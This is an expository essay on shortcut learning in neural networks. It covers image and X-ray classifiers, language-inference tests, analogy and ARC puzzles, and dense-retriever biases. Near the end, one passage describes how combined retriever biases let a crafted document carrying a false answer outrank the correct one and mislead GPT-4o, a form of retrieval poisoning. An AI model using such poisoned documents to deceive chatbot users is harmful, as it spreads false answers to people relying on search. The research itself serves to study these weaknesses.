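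The result supports the formal arguments about availability. It comes from real network designs, and the cues were equally predictive, so differences in predictivity cannot explain it. But as with the stars and moons, the training pictures do not determine which cue is right, and a person shown them might well sort by colour too.

### Backgrounds

In the Waterbirds dataset there is a right answer. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, who introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The label is the type of bird, and the background matches it 95% of the time in training:

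| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way labelled 97.3% of new pictures correctly when the researchers weighted them to match the training mix, but only 60.0% in its worst group, waterbirds on land. It labelled all of its training pictures correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it apparently memorised those exceptions, as we would expect from the max-margin theory.

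Because the researchers pasted the birds onto backgrounds they had assigned, differences between groups are much easier to attribute to the background than they would be with natural photographs. Ducks photographed in woods may be further away, partly hidden or of unusual species, and any of these could explain a lower score. However, some of the pasted pictures look odd, such as a gull floating in front of bamboo.

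### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021) documents a later case similar to that of the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Like many other groups, they took their positive and negative training scans from different collections, so anything that identified the collection also predicted the disease.

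The performance measure was AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen positive scan a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was above 0.99 on new scans from the same sources and between 0.7 and 0.8 on scans from other hospitals.

To see what the networks had used, the researchers trained a second system to alter scans so that negative ones looked positive and positive ones looked negative. It changed the lungs, but also the lettering that staff place on the film and the brightness at the image's edges. The lettering and edge brightness have nothing to do with the disease, so a radiologist would find a diagnosis based on them absurd.

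In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained a small network to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. It reached an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The X-rays reveal facts about the patient and the scan that correlate with what people eat and drink, even though knees themselves don't show diet. Preprocessing the images did not prevent this shortcut.

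The COVID-19 networks failed when the hospital changed, which is direct evidence of a shortcut. But the beer predictor may work quite well on more patients from the same clinics. Its developers would be wrong only if they concluded that drinking beer visibly changes the knee.

### Shared words

The classic conflict test for text uses natural language inference, in which a model is given two sentences and must classify whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were choosing the label "follows" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. That rule would work well on MNLI, a large training dataset. Among the MNLI pairs whose second sentence used only words from the first, the researchers counted 2,158 where it followed and 261 where it did not, so the rule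 is right for 89% of them.

HANS is a test of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the words always overlap but the second sentence follows from the first only half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, then a leading language model, scored about 84% on ordinary MNLI questions. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the second sentence followed, and did far worse than guessing when it did not.

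Later models did better without special treatment. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and its successor RoBERTa on MNLI three times each. On HANS, where guessing gives 50%, BERT averaged 52.4% and RoBERTa 74.5%. RoBERTa has much the same design but was pretrained on far more text, so broader pretraining seems to weaken this shortcut.

It did not weaken every shortcut. BERT and RoBERTa also learned to detect toxic comments in a dataset where comments that mention some religions, ethnic groups and other identities are often toxic. On the group of comments where each model did worst, RoBERTa scored 55.7%, slightly below BERT's 59.0%.

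### Finding shortcuts that nobody has guessed

McCoy's team had to suspect word overlap before they could test for it. UNMASK automates the suspicion as well as the test:

1. A large language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as "the second sentence contains *never*".
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the training data.
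3. The method then looks at examples where a pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. It drops the pattern unless the classifier gives that label more often there than when the pattern is absent.
4. One language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and another checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the usual label falls reliably, the method counts the pattern as one that the classifier uses.

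The last step matters because a pattern can be common in the data without affecting the classifier. Of ten patterns found in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern, with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold, but removing it had no reliable effect on either model.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the method on film reviews, where it should find no exploited patterns, since words like "awful" are what a sentiment classifier should use. None of the 13 patterns it could test counted as exploited. This is some evidence that the method avoids false alarms, but the control is weaker than it looks, because an edit that keeps a review equally negative presumably has to replace "awful" with another negative expression. The classifier's answer would then hardly change even if it relied entirely on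 such words.

The edits are fairly good. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the right answer. However, a rewrite that removes one pattern may also change other things, and when several patterns occur together, the method usually removes them all. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit on the effect of each pattern alone. The method also misses anything that a line of code cannot express, including topic and style.

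The first two steps work without a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava ran them on RewardBench2, a set of answers that people have marked as better or worse, used to test systems that score chatbots' replies. Length and formatting correlated with these labels in several subject areas, and for factual accuracy the predictive features were headings. They didn't test a scoring system, so the result shows only that the dataset contains shortcuts such a system could learn.

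### Sentence patterns and surnames

Large language models answer open questions, so a shortcut can affect more than a choice between three labels. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied the order of parts of speech in a sentence. "Where is Paris located?" has the order adverb, verb, name, verb. If geography questions often have this order in the training data, a model could learn to treat the order itself as a sign that a question is about geography.

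They tested this by changing the words and keeping the pattern. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" means nothing, but a model may still answer "France". They also kept a question's meaning and changed its pattern to one that the model associated with another subject, and models often failed. They first produced the effect in OLMo-2 models of several sizes, using artificial training data that tied patterns to subjects. They then found signs of it in released models, including Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

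A helpful person might also answer "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" by guessing that somebody had garbled a question about where Paris is. Failing a clear question because of its grammar is harder to excuse, and is better evidence that the model relied on the pattern when it should have relied on the meaning.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) examines a shortcut that leads models to state falsehoods. Surnames often correlate with nationalities, so a model that knows nothing about a person may infer their nationality from their name. In artificial datasets where the researchers controlled the strength of such correlations, models gave these wrong answers confidently, and larger models did no better. Checking for low confidence, a common way to detect made-up answers, therefore fails to catch them. Methods that look for signs of fabrication in a model's internal activity also failed. The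 researchers found similar problems in commercial models, including GPT-5.

Most people would not find a guess based on a surname absurd. They make the same inference themselves, and it is often right. The problem is that the model presents the guess as knowledge.

### Whether the model is mistaken

All of these cues are informative, so arguably the model did exactly what its training rewarded, and its choice looks foolish only because people expected a different one.

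Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave this objection its best experimental support in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Researchers already knew that a change too small for people to notice can make a network mislabel an image. For each photograph in the training set of CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories, the team picked a random category, altered the photograph imperceptibly until a trained network assigned it that category, and relabelled it to match. A photograph of a dog might end up labelled "ship", for example. The new labels looked random to a person.

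They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, where guessing would give 10%. Its training images had no visible connection between ships and the label "ship", so it must have learned from the invisible patterns. Those patterns must also occur in ordinary pictures of ships, which makes them real evidence of what a picture shows.

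One reply is that a classifier should be judged by how well it does its intended task, not by how well it fits its training data. A hospital wants to know whether its own patients are ill, and the lettering on another hospital's films cannot help with that. DeGrave and colleagues' networks were nearly perfect when judged against their training data but poor at identifying a new hospital's ill patients. Ilyas's experiment does not address this objection, because its test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs.

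*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model is sometimes wrong even by its own standard, although this reply concedes that it is right. The study mainly used images in which fine texture is the core feature, such as tissue under a microscope, cloth and ground surfaces. Any image can be split into components ranging from gradual changes across the whole picture (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). In the texture images, the low frequencies mostly hold shading and camera effects, yet the networks based most of their decisions on a few of these low frequencies.

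The researchers deleted those components from both the training and test images and trained new networks. Accuracy on ordinary test images rose by up to 10%. The original networks had made too little use of finer detail that predicted the labels better, so relying on the deleted components hurt accuracy even when conditions did not change. When the researchers added light fog to the test images, which mostly disturbs the low frequencies, the accuracy of the original networks fell by as much as 70%.

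Texture was the right cue to use here, but the networks used a coarser one. A general bias toward texture cannot explain both these results and those of the texture experiments, but a tendency to use whichever cue is easiest to extract might.

Still, the reply does not cover every case, because the same deletion improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.6%. This shortcut therefore barely reduced accuracy on the photographs that Ilyas's team used. Researchers have to check each dataset to learn whether relying on a surface cue is a mistake by the model's own standard. Where it is not, the objection to the cue depends on how people will use the model.

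### Edited items and ordinary use

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided how often the cues would conflict, and that choice affects how much the conflicting cases add to overall error. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 1.2%. If the network gets 40% of them wrong, those mistakes add about half a percentage point to its overall error on that mix. If a quarter of the pictures were waterbirds on land, the same error rate would add ten points.

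Editing also produces inputs that the network will rarely or never receive in normal use. How it classifies a cat with elephant skin may not predict much about how it classifies a cat in poor light. The shape-bias score also ignores answers that match neither cue. If a network gives 9 shape answers, 1 texture answer and 90 answers that match neither, its shape bias is 90%, close to the human figure, even though it got most of the images wrong.

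Natural photographs avoid the first of these problems but give researchers less control. Şirin and colleagues used NICO++, a collection that shows the same 60 kinds of things in settings such as grass, rock, water and dim light. They trained networks on four settings and tested them on another. Deleting the low frequencies raised accuracy by 8% in one combination and 4% in another, which suggests that coarse background cues also reduce accuracy on real pictures. Because the researchers chose which settings to leave out of training, these results don't give an error rate for ordinary use. Estimating one would require a sample of the pictures or questions that people actually submit, including those in which the easy cue and the right one agree.

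## Tests of analogy and word grouping

Two situations are structurally similar when their parts relate to each other in the same way, even if the parts are nothing alike. Tests of analogy check whether a solver can find this similarity, and some also include a tempting match in wording or topic. Psychologists designed many of these tests for people, who often miss the structure too.

### A hawk and a computer maker

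Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, wrote sets of short stories that separate the two kinds of likeness. In one, a hawk called Karla sees a hunter whose arrows have no feathers. He shoots at her and misses. Karla realises that he wants feathers and gives him a few of hers, and he gratefully promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

The analogous story is about Zerdia, a small country that makes the world's smartest computers. Its neighbour Gagrach attacks, but its missiles are badly aimed and the attack fails. Zerdia's government realises that Gagrach wants the computers and offers to sell it some. Gagrach promises never to attack again.

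Zerdia corresponds to the hawk, Gagrach to the hunter and the computers to the feathers. In both stories, an attack fails, the victim sees what the attacker lacks and supplies it, and the two make peace. A reader who knows the first story and half of the second can guess how the second ends.

Another story has similar characters but different causes. An eagle gives a sportsman some of her tail feathers in return for his promise not to attack eagles. He shoots her down anyway, and as she falls she sees her own feathers on the bolt. The bird, the archer and the gift all match Karla's story, but here the gift leads to the bird's death, so anyone who used Karla's story to predict the ending would get it wrong.

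### What people recall and what they judge sound

In one experiment, 36 students read 32 stories. A week later they read 20 new ones, each matching an earlier story in a particular way, and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. Other people saw the pairs side by side and rated them from 1 to 5. Some rated soundness, meaning how well a reader could infer the events of one story from the other, and some rated overall similarity.

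| What the two stories shared | Recalled | Soundness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, events and causes | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Events and causes (analogy) | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
| Characters and events (surface match) | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| Events only | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

Surface matches reminded people of the earlier story more than four times as often as analogies did, yet people rated the analogies much sounder and more similar overall. Recall therefore did not simply follow how similar people judged the stories to be.

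The size of the gap varied. In an earlier experiment, students at MIT recalled 44% of the stories when given analogies and 78% when given surface matches. In a later one, participants recalled 17% when given stories that shared characters but almost no events, which was still more than the 7% for analogies. Participants had stored the causal structure of the stories, although it did not help them recall the stories. In a fourth experiment, people who had to choose between possible matches could tell them apart by structure.

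Gentner and colleagues propose a two-stage model of memory in which a quick search collects many candidates and a slower comparison picks out those with the right structure. Embedding search resembles the quick stage.

### Scientists at work

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar doubted that such experiments show how people think about matters they know well. For *How scientists think*, he spent a year in four molecular biology laboratories and recorded their weekly meetings. He counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings. Forty compared things within one organism, 57 compared one organism with another, and only two went outside biology, including one that likened a chance laboratory result to a monkey typing Shakespeare.

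Dunbar and Blanchette (2001), in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, report that scientists often used structural similarities, unlike participants in many recall experiments. In follow-up experiments, they linked the use of structure to complex scenarios and to asking people to produce their own analogies.

This evidence is weaker against the recall experiments than it first appears. Almost all of the scientists' analogies stayed within biology, so the two things compared usually shared a topic as well as a structure. Also, 31 of the 57 comparisons between organisms came from computer searches, in which a scientist entered a gene's sequence and the computer looked for similar sequences in a database. If a similar gene in clams had a known function, the gene in malaria might have the same one. Similarity between two sequences is a surface match, though a very useful one when similar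 sequences tend to have similar functions.

People who produce an analogy may also be inventing it rather than remembering it. The encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes a study by Trench and Minervino that addressed this problem by using popular films, such as *Jurassic Park*, that the participants had already seen. The participants had to argue a case about a new situation analogous to one in a film. When the new situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of them used the film in their argument, compared with 30% when it did not.

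Thirty per cent is still substantial, and Gentner adds that experts get better at recalling purely structural matches in their own field. She also notes that surface and structural similarity often occur together in ordinary life, so recalling by surface similarity is a reasonable habit.

People therefore do not always use the relevant features. They are fairly good at recognising a shared structure when they see both situations, but much worse at thinking of the second situation unaided. A model that retrieves a story about an eagle when the right analogy is a story about a trade deal is making a common human error, but if it still chooses the eagle story when given both, it is doing worse than most people would.

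### Language models and altered problems

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such tests to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and to students at the University of California, Los Angeles. One test used strings of letters. For example, if *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, most people answer that *i j k l* should become *i j k m*. Another test used three-by-three grids of digits with one cell missing. GPT-3 did better than the average student on both tests, without training on these tasks.

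The students were better than GPT-3 at identifying analogous stories. Given a source story and two candidates, 15 of the 54 students chose the analogous candidate every time. GPT-3 did clearly better than chance only when the candidates had the same kinds of characters as the source. GPT-4, its successor, did better than GPT-3 in an early trial.

The two candidate stories in these tests had the same characters and differed only in their causes, so neither was a surface decoy. A solver had to choose between Zerdia selling computers and Zerdia being betrayed, never between a story about Zerdia and one about the eagle. A high score therefore shows that a model can detect causal structure when surface features don't distinguish the candidates, but not that it would choose a structural match over a surface match.

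Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, suspected that the models were relying on how familiar the problems looked. They changed details that should not matter to anyone who had grasped the structure:

| Problem | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit grid, missing cell at bottom right | 72% | 81% |
| Digit grid, missing cell anywhere | 77% | 48% |
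| Digit grid, with symbols for digits | 70% | 79% |
| Stories, right answer listed first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories, right answer listed second | 78% | 72% |

Moving the gap lowered GPT-4's score by more than 30 points, although the model could identify where the gap was. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference, which suggests that GPT-4 had learned something more general than facts about numbers.

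In the letter-string problems, the researchers rearranged the alphabet and told the solver the new order. On the simplest problems, people did about as well as they did with the usual alphabet, but the models' scores fell.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that models can solve the altered problems too. They used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. The model numbered the letters by their place in the new alphabet and solved the problems as arithmetic. They attribute the earlier failures partly to an inability to count. Lewis and Mitchell object that nobody needs to know that *b* is the sixth letter to see which letter follows it.

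Their control experiment supports them on this point. When they asked GPT-4 only for the next letter in a rearranged alphabet, it was right every time. It could find the next letter without counting, but often failed to use that relation within the analogy.

The story tests also had a hidden surface cue. In one problem, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten, wants to find out, and cannot reach them. In the correct match, a girl suspects that some records are bad, wants to find out, and cannot afford them. The correct match follows the original story almost sentence by sentence, but the wrong candidate does not. When the researchers reworded the correct stories to remove this parallel, GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72% and people's fell from 78% to 70%. With only 18 stories, the difference between the two drops could be due to chance, but the cue may well have helped both GPT-4 and people.

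All of these tests gave the model the candidates to choose from. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), a review, also covers an earlier test in which models had to find an analogous story in a large collection. GPT-4 and Claude, a model from Anthropic, did little better than guessing. Finding the right story seems to have been harder for the models than recognising it, as it is for people.

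### Word puzzles with planted decoys

Word-grouping puzzles supply the decoy that the story tests lack. In Connections, a daily game from the New York Times, the player sorts 16 words into four groups of four. A puzzle might include *bass*, *perch*, *pike*, *trout* and *sole*. All five are fish, but *sole* has to go with *heel*, *tongue* and *lace* as a part of a shoe, because that group would otherwise have only three words. The British television quiz Only Connect has a round with the same format.

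Early scores were low. *Connecting the Dots* (Samadarshi et al., 2024) tested several language models on 438 Connections puzzles. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completely solved 18% of them, and expert human players did much better.

*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Naeini et al., 2023) tests the effect of the decoys with easier versions of the Only Connect puzzles. One version mixes groups from different puzzles, which removes most of the planted overlaps. Models did better on the easier versions, as we would expect if the decoys had been misleading them. However, unrelated groups are easier for anyone to separate, so the improvement does not show that models are more easily misled than people.

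Both studies predate reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Such a model can try *sole* with the fish, find that this leaves the shoe group a word short, and start again. The early scores are therefore a poor guide to what models could do in 2026.

### Grid puzzles and the intended rule

The best-known test of abstract structure is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rules use simple ideas such as objects, counting and containment, and the puzzles are meant to be unfamiliar.

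Scores have risen quickly. On the first version of ARC-AGI, the best program in the 2024 competition got about 54%, and an early version of OpenAI's o3 soon reached 88%. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) introduced a harder version, on which o3 scored 3%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on the harder version, according to results from ARC Prize, which runs the tests, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

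A third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the solver in interactive environments. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of them and leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

A correct grid does not show which rule a model used, just as a correct label does not show whether a network used shape or texture. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models to state their rules as well. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles, each built around one idea such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

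In one puzzle, the intended rule is to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 received the colours as numbers and instead proposed finding the least common numbers, sorting them and returning the second smallest. In the examples, the middle colour happened to have the second-smallest number. The answer was right, but the numbers were assigned arbitrarily, so a different assignment could have made the rule fail.

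With the grids presented as numbers, o3 got up to 77% of the puzzles right, compared with 73% for people, who saw pictures. But when o3 also had access to programming tools, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

The gap between o3 and people may be smaller than it looks. The researchers could not classify the rules behind roughly 19% of people's correct answers. Some of those rules were probably unintended. If all of them were, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26%. People might also use the colour codes if they saw numbers instead of pictures, but nobody has tested this.

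The grids matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases that the team checked, although a model may not have used the rule it stated. When the researchers repeated 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category each time for only a little over half of the puzzles, so a model may find the intended structure on one attempt and a numerical coincidence on the next.

When o3 worked from images with tools, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. Accuracy therefore understated its grasp of the structure, instead of overstating it as it did when the model worked from numbers.

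Testing each puzzle with more grids makes it easier to catch a rule that gives the right answer by luck. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and tested recent open-weight models on them. The model with the best average, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right but solved all ten in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

If the model had either known a puzzle's rule and applied it without error, or not known it at all, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles. If its successes had been spread at random, the figure would be about 1%, since 0.63 to the tenth power is roughly 0.01. The actual figure is between the two, so the model must often have had a rule that worked for only some of the grids, or a correct rule that it applied unreliably.

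It was strongest on puzzles about the centre of the grid (83%) and much weaker on counting (33%) and on judging whether things were the same or different (36%). Mondorf and colleagues also examined how models represent the puzzles internally. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, tended to cluster together even when their scenes were quite different. This clustering reflects a kind of structural similarity, although it did not follow the benchmark's own concepts, such as "inside and outside".

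### Finding structure and looking for it

The ARC results show that the best models can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, at least in grids, so it is no longer reasonable to say that models can only match surface features. There is similar evidence from mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in a single attempt in May 2026. But ARC scores do not show how often models reached the correct answer through the intended rule. In preliminary tests, Beger and colleagues found signs that models also overfit to the number codes in the first two versions of ARC, though the models they used are now old.

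The scores also don't show whether a model would look for the structure without being told to, because every ARC puzzle is presented as having a rule to find. An older experiment with people shows how much being told can matter. Participants had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without burning the healthy flesh around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people think of this unaided. About 30% did after reading a story about soldiers converging on a fort, and about 75% did when they were also given a hint that the story might be relevant.

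Webb and colleagues tried the same problem on GPT-3. The model solved it after reading only the soldiers' story, but failed when two irrelevant stories were included. When they told it to consider the earlier stories, it picked out the right one and solved the problem. This was an informal trial of a model that is now very old, so newer models may not need the hint. Still, a test that tells a model there is a hidden rule cannot show whether the model would find the rule without being told, and everyday questions seldom come with a hint. For example, someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash does not add that the car has to get there too.

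## Embedding distance and errors in document retrieval

People and language models can both recognise a good match more easily than they can find one in a large collection. A search engine has to find the match, usually from a short query that omits the searcher's purpose.

Older search engines compare words. The standard formula, BM25, scores a document by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for document length. It cannot match "physician" with "doctor". A dense retriever compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers. It computes one embedding for each document in advance and one for each query, then returns the documents with the highest dot product or cosine similarity. This is fast even with millions of documents, but the system has to reduce each document to a single embedding before receiving the query.

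### How a dense retriever learns

Developers train a dense retriever on pairs of texts that they treat as matches, such as a question and a passage that answers it. The other texts in the same training batch usually serve as non-matches. A common loss function, InfoNCE, compares the similarity s⁺ of the matching pair with the similarity s⁻ of each non-match:

loss = −log( e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) )

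The constant τ controls how much the closest non-matches count. Training lowers the loss by moving a query closer to its match and further from the rest.

The formula's only information about relevance comes from the developers' choice of training pairs, so two texts end up close together if they are alike in the ways that the texts within those pairs were alike. The formula doesn't refer to answers or usefulness.

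Contriever, a widely used open retriever, learns from pairs of passages cut from the same document. Two passages from an article on goldfish share a topic and vocabulary, but neither is the answer to a question. MS MARCO, a large training collection, pairs real Bing queries with passages labelled for relevance. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training. On ordinary factual questions, Contriever placed a correct passage in its top ten 41% of the time, and 71% after further training on MS MARCO. The original version also did not score documents that contained the answer higher than similar documents without it.

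How much a retriever learns also depends on which non-matching passages it trains on. Suppose that τ is 0.1, a query has a similarity of 0.8 with its match, and two passages on other topics score 0.2 and 0.1. The loss is about 0.003, so the retriever learns almost nothing from this example. If a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't answer the question replaces the one that scored 0.2, and it scores 0.7, the loss rises to about 0.31. Without such passages, a retriever that has learned to match topics gets little further training in recognising answers, much as a classifier that has learned an easy feature may learn little about a harder one.

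In most training data for dense retrievers, relevant texts are also similar to the query, and most non-matches are unrelated to it. Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) suggest in *LUCid* that this is why dense retrievers overlook useful texts on other topics. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a retriever on different query-text pairs.

### Rescaling and cosine similarity

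Cosine similarity can also mislead for a reason that has nothing to do with the choice of pairs. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models that predict which items a person will choose. Such a model gives each user an embedding u and each item an embedding b, and predicts the user's interest from their dot product:

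score = u₁b₁ + u₂b₂ + … 

Now multiply the first number in every user's embedding by some constant d₁, and divide the first number in every item's embedding by the same constant. The product is unchanged, since (d₁u₁) × (b₁/d₁) = u₁b₁. The same works for every other dimension, each with its own constant, so all the predictions stay the same. But the cosine between two items b and c becomes

cos = Σ(bₖcₖ/dₖ²) / ( √Σ(bₖ²/dₖ²) × √Σ(cₖ²/dₖ²) )

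which does depend on the constants. An example with two items and one user shows how much:

| Scaling | Items | User | Predicted scores | Cosine between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 3) | 5 and −1 | 0 |
| Second number: items ÷ 10, user × 10 | (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) | (2, 30) | 5 and −1 | 0.98 |
| First number: items ÷ 10, user × 10 | (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) | (20, 3) | 5 and −1 | −0.98 |

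In the second row, the cosine is (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.98. So the same predictions are compatible with two items being unrelated, almost identical or almost opposite.

Whether training leaves this freedom depends on the regulariser, a penalty that developers add to the loss to discourage overfitting. The models in the paper have two tables of numbers: A, which turns a user's past choices into the user's embedding, and B, which holds the item embeddings. One regulariser penalises large values in the product ABᵀ. Rescaling doesn't change that product, so training doesn't favour one scaling over another. In the extreme case where the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0.

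The other regulariser penalises the user and item embeddings separately, which removes the freedom to rescale dimensions. In the example, the second dimension adds 9d² + 2/d² to the penalty. This sum is smallest when d is about 0.69, so other scalings of that dimension no longer satisfy the training objective equally well. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity in practice.

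The researchers also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items from five known groups. Scaling the same trained model in different ways greatly changed which items appeared similar, even though they avoided extreme scalings.

The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems but don't demonstrate this. The freedom to rescale embeddings disappears if developers train a model directly on cosine similarity, because rescaling would then change the scores that the loss function measures. A dense retriever that searches with the same score it was trained on therefore avoids this problem. The risk arises when developers train embeddings for one comparison, such as users with items, and then use cosine for another, such as items with items, as some recommendation systems do.

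Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found a different distortion in BERT, where cosine similarity understates how close two uses of a common word are in meaning. They used pairs of sentences that share a word, sometimes with the same meaning and sometimes not. For the most common words, experts had labelled 54% of the pairs as having the same meaning, but only 25% were classified that way using a cutoff on cosine similarity. BERT's embeddings of a common word are more spread out than those of a rarer word, which lowers the cosines between them.

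### Documents designed to mislead

To find out what dense retrievers respond to, Fayyaz and colleagues used Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts. They turned facts into questions, such as which series the episode "Lost Verizon" belongs to, and built pairs of documents that differed in one respect. Each test used 250 questions. In the four tests below, both documents contained the answer:

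| Bias | Document with the higher score | Document with the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Spells a name as the query does ("Seyhun") | Uses another spelling ("Seyhoun") |
| Position | Gives the answer at the start | Gives the answer at the end |
| Brevity | Contains only the sentence with the answer | Adds the rest of the article |
| Repetition | Adds two sentences that repeat the name | Adds two sentences without the name |

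The preference for short documents probably comes from compression. Contriever, for example, averages the embeddings of all the words in a document, so every unrelated sentence dilutes the one that contains the answer.

These preferences are not always mistakes, since many searchers also prefer a short document with the answer at the top. The test statistics measure how consistently the scores differed, not how often the difference would change a list of search results.

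The researchers then combined the biases so that they favored a misleading document over one containing the answer. One question was who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The misleading document repeats the game's name twice and adds that it received mixed reviews. The other document names the publisher, Ubisoft, in a sentence placed in the middle of eight sentences about a town in Nigeria. Contriever gave the document with the answer the higher score in only 0.4% of such pairs. Dragon+, one of the best retrievers on ordinary questions, did so in 1.2%. The highest rate for any retriever tested was 8.0%.

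A person who wanted to know the publisher would choose the document that names it. However, few real descriptions of a Nigerian town include a sentence about a video game. On ordinary questions, Dragon+ placed a correct passage from a collection of about 2.7 million in its top ten 74% of the time. The figures below 10% therefore show how much these preferences can hurt retrieval when combined, not how often search fails.

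Many chatbots answer questions by retrieving documents and giving them to a language model. When Fayyaz and colleagues gave GPT-4o the document containing the answer, it answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. With the misleading document, its accuracy was close to what it achieved with no document. They then added a false answer to the misleading document. The retrievers still ranked it above the correct document every time, and accuracy fell by 34% compared with using no document. The false answer caused most of that drop, and someone who wanted to deceive a chatbot could exploit this effect. Without the false answer, the misleading document did little harm beyond taking the place of a useful one.

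### When the useful text is on another topic

In those tests, the right document mentioned the subject of the question, but sometimes the text a person needs has no obvious connection to the query. A 15-year-old who asks a chatbot for a workout routine needs different advice than a 75-year-old, and the only clue to the person's age may be an old conversation about school or retirement. Information scientists call a text situationally relevant if it is useful for the person's task, whether or not its topic or wording matches the query.

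Okite and colleagues built LUCid to test whether systems can find such texts. It has 1,936 queries, each with a history of up to 500 past conversations. To check whether older tests of chatbots' memory already measured this ability, they defined a score called Proximity Advantage:

PA = (1/N) × Σ 1[ c̄ᵢ > cos(qᵢ, sᵢ) ]

For each of the N queries, c̄ᵢ is the average cosine similarity between the query qᵢ and the past conversations needed to answer it, and sᵢ is a random irrelevant conversation from the same history. The bracket equals 1 if the needed conversations are, on average, closer to the query than the random one is, and 0 otherwise. If they are closer for three queries out of four, PA is 75%. At 50%, similarity does not help distinguish a needed conversation from a random one.

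| Test | Proximity Advantage |
|---|---|
| PrefEval | 98.7% |
| LongMemEval | 97.8% |
| PersonaMem | 91.2% |
| ImplexConv | 61.1% |
| LUCid | 51.2% |
| LUCid, hard subset | 22.1% |

A system could do well on the first three tests just by matching topics, so high scores on them are weak evidence that it can find whatever a user needs.

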